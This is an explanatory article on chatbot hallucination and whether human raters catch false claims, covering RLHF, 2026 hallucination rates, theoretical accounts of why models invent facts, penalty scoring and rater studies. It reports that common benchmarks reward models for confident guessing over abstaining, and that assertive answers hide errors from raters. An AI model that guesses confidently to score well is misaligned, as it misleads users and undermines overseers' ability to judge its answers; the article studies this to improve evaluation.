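# Hallucination in chatbot answers and whether human raters catch it with web search

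## What hallucination is and how human raters judge chatbot answers

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or invented. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A hallucination may be as small as a wrong year in an otherwise correct biography or as large as an invented court case. It usually reads as fluently as the true sentences around it.

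AI companies and researchers pay people to judge chatbot answers, and use the judgements to train new models and measure finished ones. These people are called raters, annotators or labellers, and their work is called annotation. Raters overlook many errors, which can affect both training and measurement. An obvious remedy is to let them look things up, and since the early 2020s several groups have run experiments in which raters check answers on the web or read evidence that an AI has gathered for them.

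The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of failure. A chatbot may state something false about the world, for instance that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1950 (it moved in 1927). Or it may contradict a document the user supplied, for instance by giving a notice period of 60 days in its summary of a contract that sets 30. A rater can catch the wrong notice period by reading the contract, but has to know Australian history or look it up to catch the wrong year, so web search matters for errors of the first kind. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic treats factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" as distinct failures in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model).

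Most answers mix true and false statements, so a careful checker assesses each claim separately. A claim is a single statement in an answer that someone can judge true or false on its own.

### How raters enter training and evaluation

Developers begin building a chatbot by training a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After "The capital of France is", such a model gives a high probability to "Paris". To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. No part of this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, which is one of several reasons models invent facts.

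A model at this stage continues text well but is a poor assistant. Developers then show it examples of good answers, and many go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters would probably approve. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In the usual set-up, if the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

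1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The reward model gives an answer a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it scores one point higher, and a 95% chance if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

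Raters cannot read the millions of answers that a chatbot produces in training, so the reward model, which is trained only on the raters' choices, scores the answers instead. If a rater misses a false date in one of two answers and picks that answer for its clearer style, the reward model's training data will include an example in which the answer with the false date is marked as better.

Developers today combine human ratings with other signals, such as software checks of mathematics answers and computer code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the training data, but does not give the share that consists of ratings.

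Human raters also measure how good a model is once it is finished. In 2026, fact checkers and data scientists at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the team annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency from day to day, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

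### What a rater does

In a typical rating task, the rater sees a question with one or two answers, and a page of instructions explaining what makes an answer good. The rater reads, thinks for a few minutes, and either gives a score, say from 1 to 7, or picks the better answer. Both are preference ratings, which judge overall quality. Overall quality includes accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone, and the rating doesn't show how much weight the rater gave to each.

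In other tasks, raters judge accuracy more directly, sometimes on a scale with named levels. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarises a 2026 study in BMJ Open that graded health answers from five popular chatbots and put half of them in the two categories named in the title. The most detailed tasks split an answer into claims, and raters judge each one.

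An invented example shows the problem a rater faces. Someone asks a chatbot for a short history of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and it answers: "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge. William Arrol's company built it. It opened in March 1890. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2011." The first three claims are true, but the fourth is false because UNESCO listed the bridge in 2015.

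Rereading the answer does not reveal the error, because all four sentences are short, specific and consistent with one another. The false claim is the last one, which gives the wrong year for the bridge's UNESCO listing. An attentive reader could have spotted a contradiction by logic alone, such as an opening in 1890 and a start of construction in 1895, but a bridge from 1890 could have joined the UNESCO list in any year since the list began. UNESCO listed it in 2015. A rater who already knows that or spends a minute on UNESCO's website will catch the error. Other raters have to guess, and they are likely to guess that the claim is true because the other three look well informed.

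### False acceptance and false alarm

Researchers measure raters' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with a gold label, which is the verdict the researchers treat as correct. It may come from experts or from agreement among several careful checkers, and sometimes researchers know it in advance because they planted the error themselves. For the claim about UNESCO, the gold label is "false". Gold labels can be wrong, in which case a rater who was right is counted as mistaken.

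A rater makes a false acceptance when they judge a claim or answer to be correct but the gold label says it is wrong, and a false alarm when they judge it to be wrong but the gold label says it is correct. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that raters accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims that they reject.

Three hypothetical raters each judge the same 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The first accepts every claim and the second rejects every claim. The third checks with some care and rejects 14 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones.

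| Rater | False acceptance | False alarm | Verdicts that match the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20% |
| Checks with some care | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 86% |

A study that reported only the share of errors caught would rank the rater who rejects everything first, even though that rater's judgments are useless. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because the rater who accepts everything scores 80%, only six points below the rater who actually judged the claims. An experiment on web search therefore has to report both the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims rejected, which are false alarms. If raters with a search engine reject more false claims, they may have found evidence or only become more suspicious of everything, and the false-alarm rate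 helps to distinguish the two.

False alarms also make up a larger share of rejections as models improve. If the careful rater's two rates stay the same but only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, the rater catches 35 errors and wrongly rejects 95 true claims. Nearly three in four rejections are then mistakes.

### How common hallucination is in 2026

A chatbot's hallucination rate depends on the difficulty of the questions, access to web search, and whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 19% of four-claim answers contain at least one error, as do about 64% of twenty-claim answers.

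The clearest recent figures come from a test of what models can recall without searching the web. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. In the resulting version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 12% of the questions. On the remaining 9%, it gave a partial answer or said it did not know.

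Artificial Analysis defines its published "hallucination rate" differently, as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12 in 21, or 57%, so when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Its high ranking is a reason to interpret the rate cautiously, because a model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%, just as a rater who rejected every claim would never accept a false one.

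For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and had the new model answer instead. It measured how often a response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not state whether the models could search the web in this test. It warns that the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which a model had already made an error.

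A much lower number has had more publicity. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These figures probably do not measure false statements about the world. They appear in a table of alignment results, alongside tests of whether the model respects restrictions, and the roughly threefold difference fits the announcement's claim that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor to misdescribe its own capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found archived copies of the announcement in which Astra's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

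The rate of fabricated facts in ordinary conversations is known only roughly. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and an automated judge labelled the new replies. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as "very low", but adds that the judge is less precise in this category, so more of its flags are false alarms.

Outside testers who choose subjects of public importance find more errors. In May 2026, before the release of GPT-6, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also graded the chatbots' choice of sources, which suggests that at least some of the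 answers drew on the web. The 36% is the share of answers with any error, so the share of individual claims that were false was probably much lower.

Full Fact describes its results as mixed. The chatbots were reliable on many of the 22 questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic topics. However, they repeatedly presented outdated information as current and stated rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The report's introduction does not mention whether the chatbots could search the web. Search might have corrected some of the outdated answers, but chatbot answers do not always reflect corrections published online. In a separate analysis that August, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false stories then circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before and after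 the charity published articles about those images and stories.

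## Why models invent facts

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give a date only if it knew one. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word, makes hallucinations likely, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards them for guessing. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), adds an experiment on four leading models.

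### From judging statements to writing them

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from the training text. To exclude these, Kalai and colleagues assume that every training sentence is true, and show that a model would still make errors. Their proof links writing a statement to the easier task of judging whether one is valid.

1. Take all plausible statements of some kind, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Write |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each.
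2. Set up a test of judgement. Half of the test items are valid statements, which appear as often as they would in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the language model as the judge. A language model gives every statement a probability, so count it as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise.
4. Compare the share of test items that the judge gets wrong, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), with the share of errors in what the model writes, err.

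The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The rate at which a model writes errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges test items, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold in step 3 and the share of training text that does.

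The factor of two comes from the design of the test. A false statement that the judge accepts appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. The judge may also reject true statements because the model gives them very low probabilities. If these make up 20% of the training text, they make up 10% of the test. When δ is zero, statements with probability at most 1/|E| also make up 20% of the model's output. Nearly all of that 20% is false, because there are few true statements and each has such a low probability.

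In an invented example, people mention the birthdays of 1,000 individuals equally often, and the model's training text includes 800 of those birthdays. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model reproduces the 800 birthdays correctly, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects all of them, including the 200 correct ones. The judge is therefore wrong on 10% of the test. The bound is then 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%, and the model's true error rate is 19.9%.

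The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people, or by saying "I don't know". But then all of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ would rise to 20% and the bound would no longer require any errors.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it penalises the model for giving low probabilities to text that people wrote. Training tends to scale all the probabilities above the threshold up or down if that would reduce the penalty, and δ measures how much the penalty would respond. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning,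 which fits this explanation.

### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out an earlier version of this answer in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which studied arbitrary facts, the kind nobody can deduce from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. People write many such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them a fair amount of probability, but almost any specific one it composes will be false.

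The model's error rate on these facts depends on how many of them its training text left out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. If you picked one mention of a fact at random from the training text, it would be new to someone who had read all the other mentions only if that fact appeared nowhere else. The chance of picking something new is therefore the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once. The next mention from outside the training text has roughly the same chance of being new.

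Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. They assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. If half of all training posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, at least about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be invented.

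Their model of the problem had no questions and no abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and named the share the singleton rate, sr. For N training examples, and questions that each have at least *m* possible wrong answers, they show that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, which is a share of statements rather than people, is then 20%. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. If δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated model that would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only 10,000 statements,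 however, the third term would be about 90 points and the bound would be useless.

The theorem fits the familiar observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which texts mention repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborated the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

The paper makes two idealised assumptions. The first is that each question has one correct answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions. The second is that users ask questions in the same proportions as they are answered in the training text. The paper acknowledges that the second is unrealistic, but predicts that real conditions would produce more errors.

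A more serious limitation is that the singleton rate does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Few book and article titles should be singletons, because they appear on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other works' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearer example of a poor model is a spelling question. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and gets the right number, 1.

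Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, say that it is, and offer a proof. They list all models and all questions, and define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so that every model is wrong about something. But the proof counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who treat abstention as valid, point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers, which abstained on everything else, would never hallucinate. If a hallucination has to be a false statement, then, the proof does not show that it is inevitable. Such a program would be a poor chatbot, though, and the practical difficulty is getting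 a model to abstain when it should while still answering most questions.

### Why later training leaves errors in place

Training after pretraining can move a model away from calibration, and developers use it partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues agree that it helps, citing studies in which RLHF reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They attribute the remaining errors to developers choosing models and training methods based on test scores.

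Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of matching someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another AI model grades answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer that contains some hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, while an answer that does not help the user, which could include an abstention, gets 3 or 4.

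OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

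The *Nature* version repeats the test and adds a run in which the newer model was told always to make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, passing o4-mini's, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. For every hundred questions, the extra guesses added about six correct answers and 56 wrong ones.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing is due to the tests. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed influence is through developers keeping the data, methods and model versions that score well. Neither version of the paper reports training otherwise identical models towards differently scored tests, which would measure the effect. Other pressures, such as raters' preference for confident answers, may also encourage guessing.

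Web search reduces hallucination but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a model that guesses will still outscore one that abstains.

### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

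*p* − L(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen threshold *t*, set L/(1 + L) equal to *t* and solve for L, which gives L = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
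|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Artificial Analysis's published net score uses a penalty of 1, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%. Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 would fall to about 43 with a penalty of 3, and to about −29 with a penalty of 9 (a threshold of 90%), below the 0 that a model would score by never answering. However, the model was not told about those penalties, and might have abstained more if it had been.

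Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state how the grader will score it, which they call an open rubric. They also want developers to add these scoring rules to the main benchmarks, because specialised hallucination tests have had little influence. Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, which they credit to earlier researchers.

The paper acknowledges some drawbacks to the rule. Real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong figure for the capacity of a lift, but the rule penalises both equally. It also makes no allowance for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1950".

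Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with commercial products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The products receive only the questions, so their scores reflect how readily they abstain in normal use.

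### What happened when researchers stated the rule

The experiment in *Nature* tested four models released in 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and added a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the check |
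|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. The authors conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt such checks. But the check also raised every score when the authors applied the same penalty without stating it. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalty alone was therefore enough to reward the check.

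Stating the rule also helped without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told of the penalty and 0.05 when it was not. The paper also reports gains from the check when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the check was a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if it had abstained on every question.

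Smaller models respond even less to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. The wording of the instruction affected abstention much more than the threshold did. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

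One possible reason is that the models could not tell how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them their own answer to a question, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold for answering) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. The models barely used the threshold even when told the probability, so not knowing it cannot be the whole explanation.

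Moon had more success applying the threshold outside the model. A separate program took the model's estimate that its answer was true, corrected it using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the corrected figure fell below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right; at 75%, it answered 17% and got 82% right; and at 90%, it answered 4% and got 89% right. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than one that always abstained.

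These are small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment adjusted somewhat to the threshold. Still, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model's decision to abstain depends on how likely it is to be right. Testing for this requires varying the penalty and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can also add errors. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, some of which contain facts the model has not learned. Several researchers had suspected that such examples teach a model to make statements it has no basis for.

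In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that was then a year old. They asked the model each question using ten different prompts and sampled many answers. If the model never produced the correct answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

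The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they had done little harm. The harm came with longer training. In the copy trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a straight line described the results well:

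accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer open models but explained it differently. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

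To find the cause, the researchers invented facts about made-up entities, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others with random codes for names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the codes caused almost no such mistakes, even when the model learned a million of them. These results suggest interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar form. If fine-tuning simply taught the model to make up answers, both kinds of name should have had a similar effect.

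Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model during fine-tuning when its predictions drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a simpler precaution, mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data, helps only partly.

Both fine-tuning studies measure hallucination mainly by the loss of correct answers, and Kaplan and colleagues define it as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Forgetting an answer this way is a different failure from inventing a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

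### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Chatbots often decline to answer when asked about someone they have never come across. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this and how the process can fail. The study identifies "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and maps how they affect one another.

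Researchers found that a model's features associated with being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question. Other features, which respond to well-known people and things, suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, because the familiar name had switched off the default refusal. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, it answered that it did not know. The researchers then artificially activated the "known entity" features while asking about Batkin, and the model replied that he played chess.

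The same thing can apparently happen without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

If that is right, the risk is greatest for subjects that a model has partly learned. OpenAI makes a similar point with languages. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas one with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. The Anthropic study examined only a few prompts in detail, all in one model, and its method captures only part of the model's computation. It shows that a known-entity signal can cause a hallucination, but does not estimate how many ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

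## How confident wording hides errors from raters

People often judge how far to believe a speaker by how sure they sound, which is a poor guide with chatbots. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five recent open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 2% used emphatic words like "definitely", and most were plain statements. A hedge is a useful warning, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

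The main study of how tone affects raters is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The models it tested, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to chatbots in 2026. But the study is about how people judge text, and there is less reason to think that has changed.

### What overall scores leave out

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors, repetition, bad grammar and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

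Raters agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Raters can recognize a refusal just by reading the answer, but to spot a factual error they have to know the facts or check them.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The regression can't show whether the raters who gave the scores cared little about accuracy or didn't notice the errors. It may also understate the effect of factual errors, because it relied on the first group's error labels, and random mistakes in labels make an effect look smaller.

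Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 everyday questions with specified flaws, then checked and edited the results. Raters compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one answer's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score against it is

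1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

| Answer | Crowd raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Among crowd raters, the correct long answer had an expected score of only 59% against the long answer with major errors, which had an expected score of 58% against the short correct one. The errors were obvious; one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Among the experts, the correct long answer had an expected score of 83% against the one with major errors. However, the experts were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists in the subjects, and they judged only 200 comparisons.

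### How a general impression affects factual ratings

Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. For example, a rater might see a request to describe a kettle followed by a description of a garden chair. Such an answer should lose marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the raters' instructions were to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

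The raters gave the mismatched answer a lower rating than its partner over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked it as less relevant and no more repetitive. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and more often as self-contradictory.

This resembles what psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a standard definition from 1977: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Some raters may instead have misunderstood the task, because an accurate description of a chair would be wrong if read as a description of a kettle.

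A halo effect can also lead raters to miss a false claim. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 78% of the explanations with invented details when the AI's verdict was wrong by the researchers' benchmark, but in only 51% when it was right. They also reported errors in 27% of the sound explanations when the verdict was wrong and 4% when it was right. Participants were therefore less likely to report an error when the verdict was right, whether or not the explanation contained one.

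Wu and Aji tried to address this problem by collecting separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, but found no significant improvement among crowd raters.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the tone of answers. They instructed models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Five models produced 1,500 answers, including a set with no special instruction. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

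The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained. To estimate the true rates, the three authors labelled 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Raters | Authors | Raters' rate as a share of authors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
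| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the authors found more in the assertive answers. If every error the raters reported was real, they caught roughly 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive answers. Language complexity had little effect on how many errors they reported.

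The raters' figures probably understate how many errors individual raters caught. In the first experiment, the researchers collected four verdicts on each answer and kept the most common one. They used a similar procedure in the second. If each rater independently caught 30% of errors, combining four verdicts this way would record only about 22% as caught, counting each tie as half a catch.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers, not just their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual statements. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it did not know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Such changes in content may explain some of the difference between the styles.

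### Time, search and the authors' own labels

The raters who missed these errors could have looked up the facts. The instructions in the paper's appendix asked raters checking for errors to "use Wikipedia or Google" to verify facts, but did not ask this of raters giving overall scores.

The appendix mentions no time limit, but raters probably worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. A rater had to read the prompt, which might include a whole news article, read both answers, and judge each one on seven to ten types of error. Because the payment was fixed, every minute spent searching lowered the rater's hourly pay. The paper does not report how many raters searched. Its results come from people who were allowed to search but had little time or financial reason to do so, and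 are not a controlled test of search.

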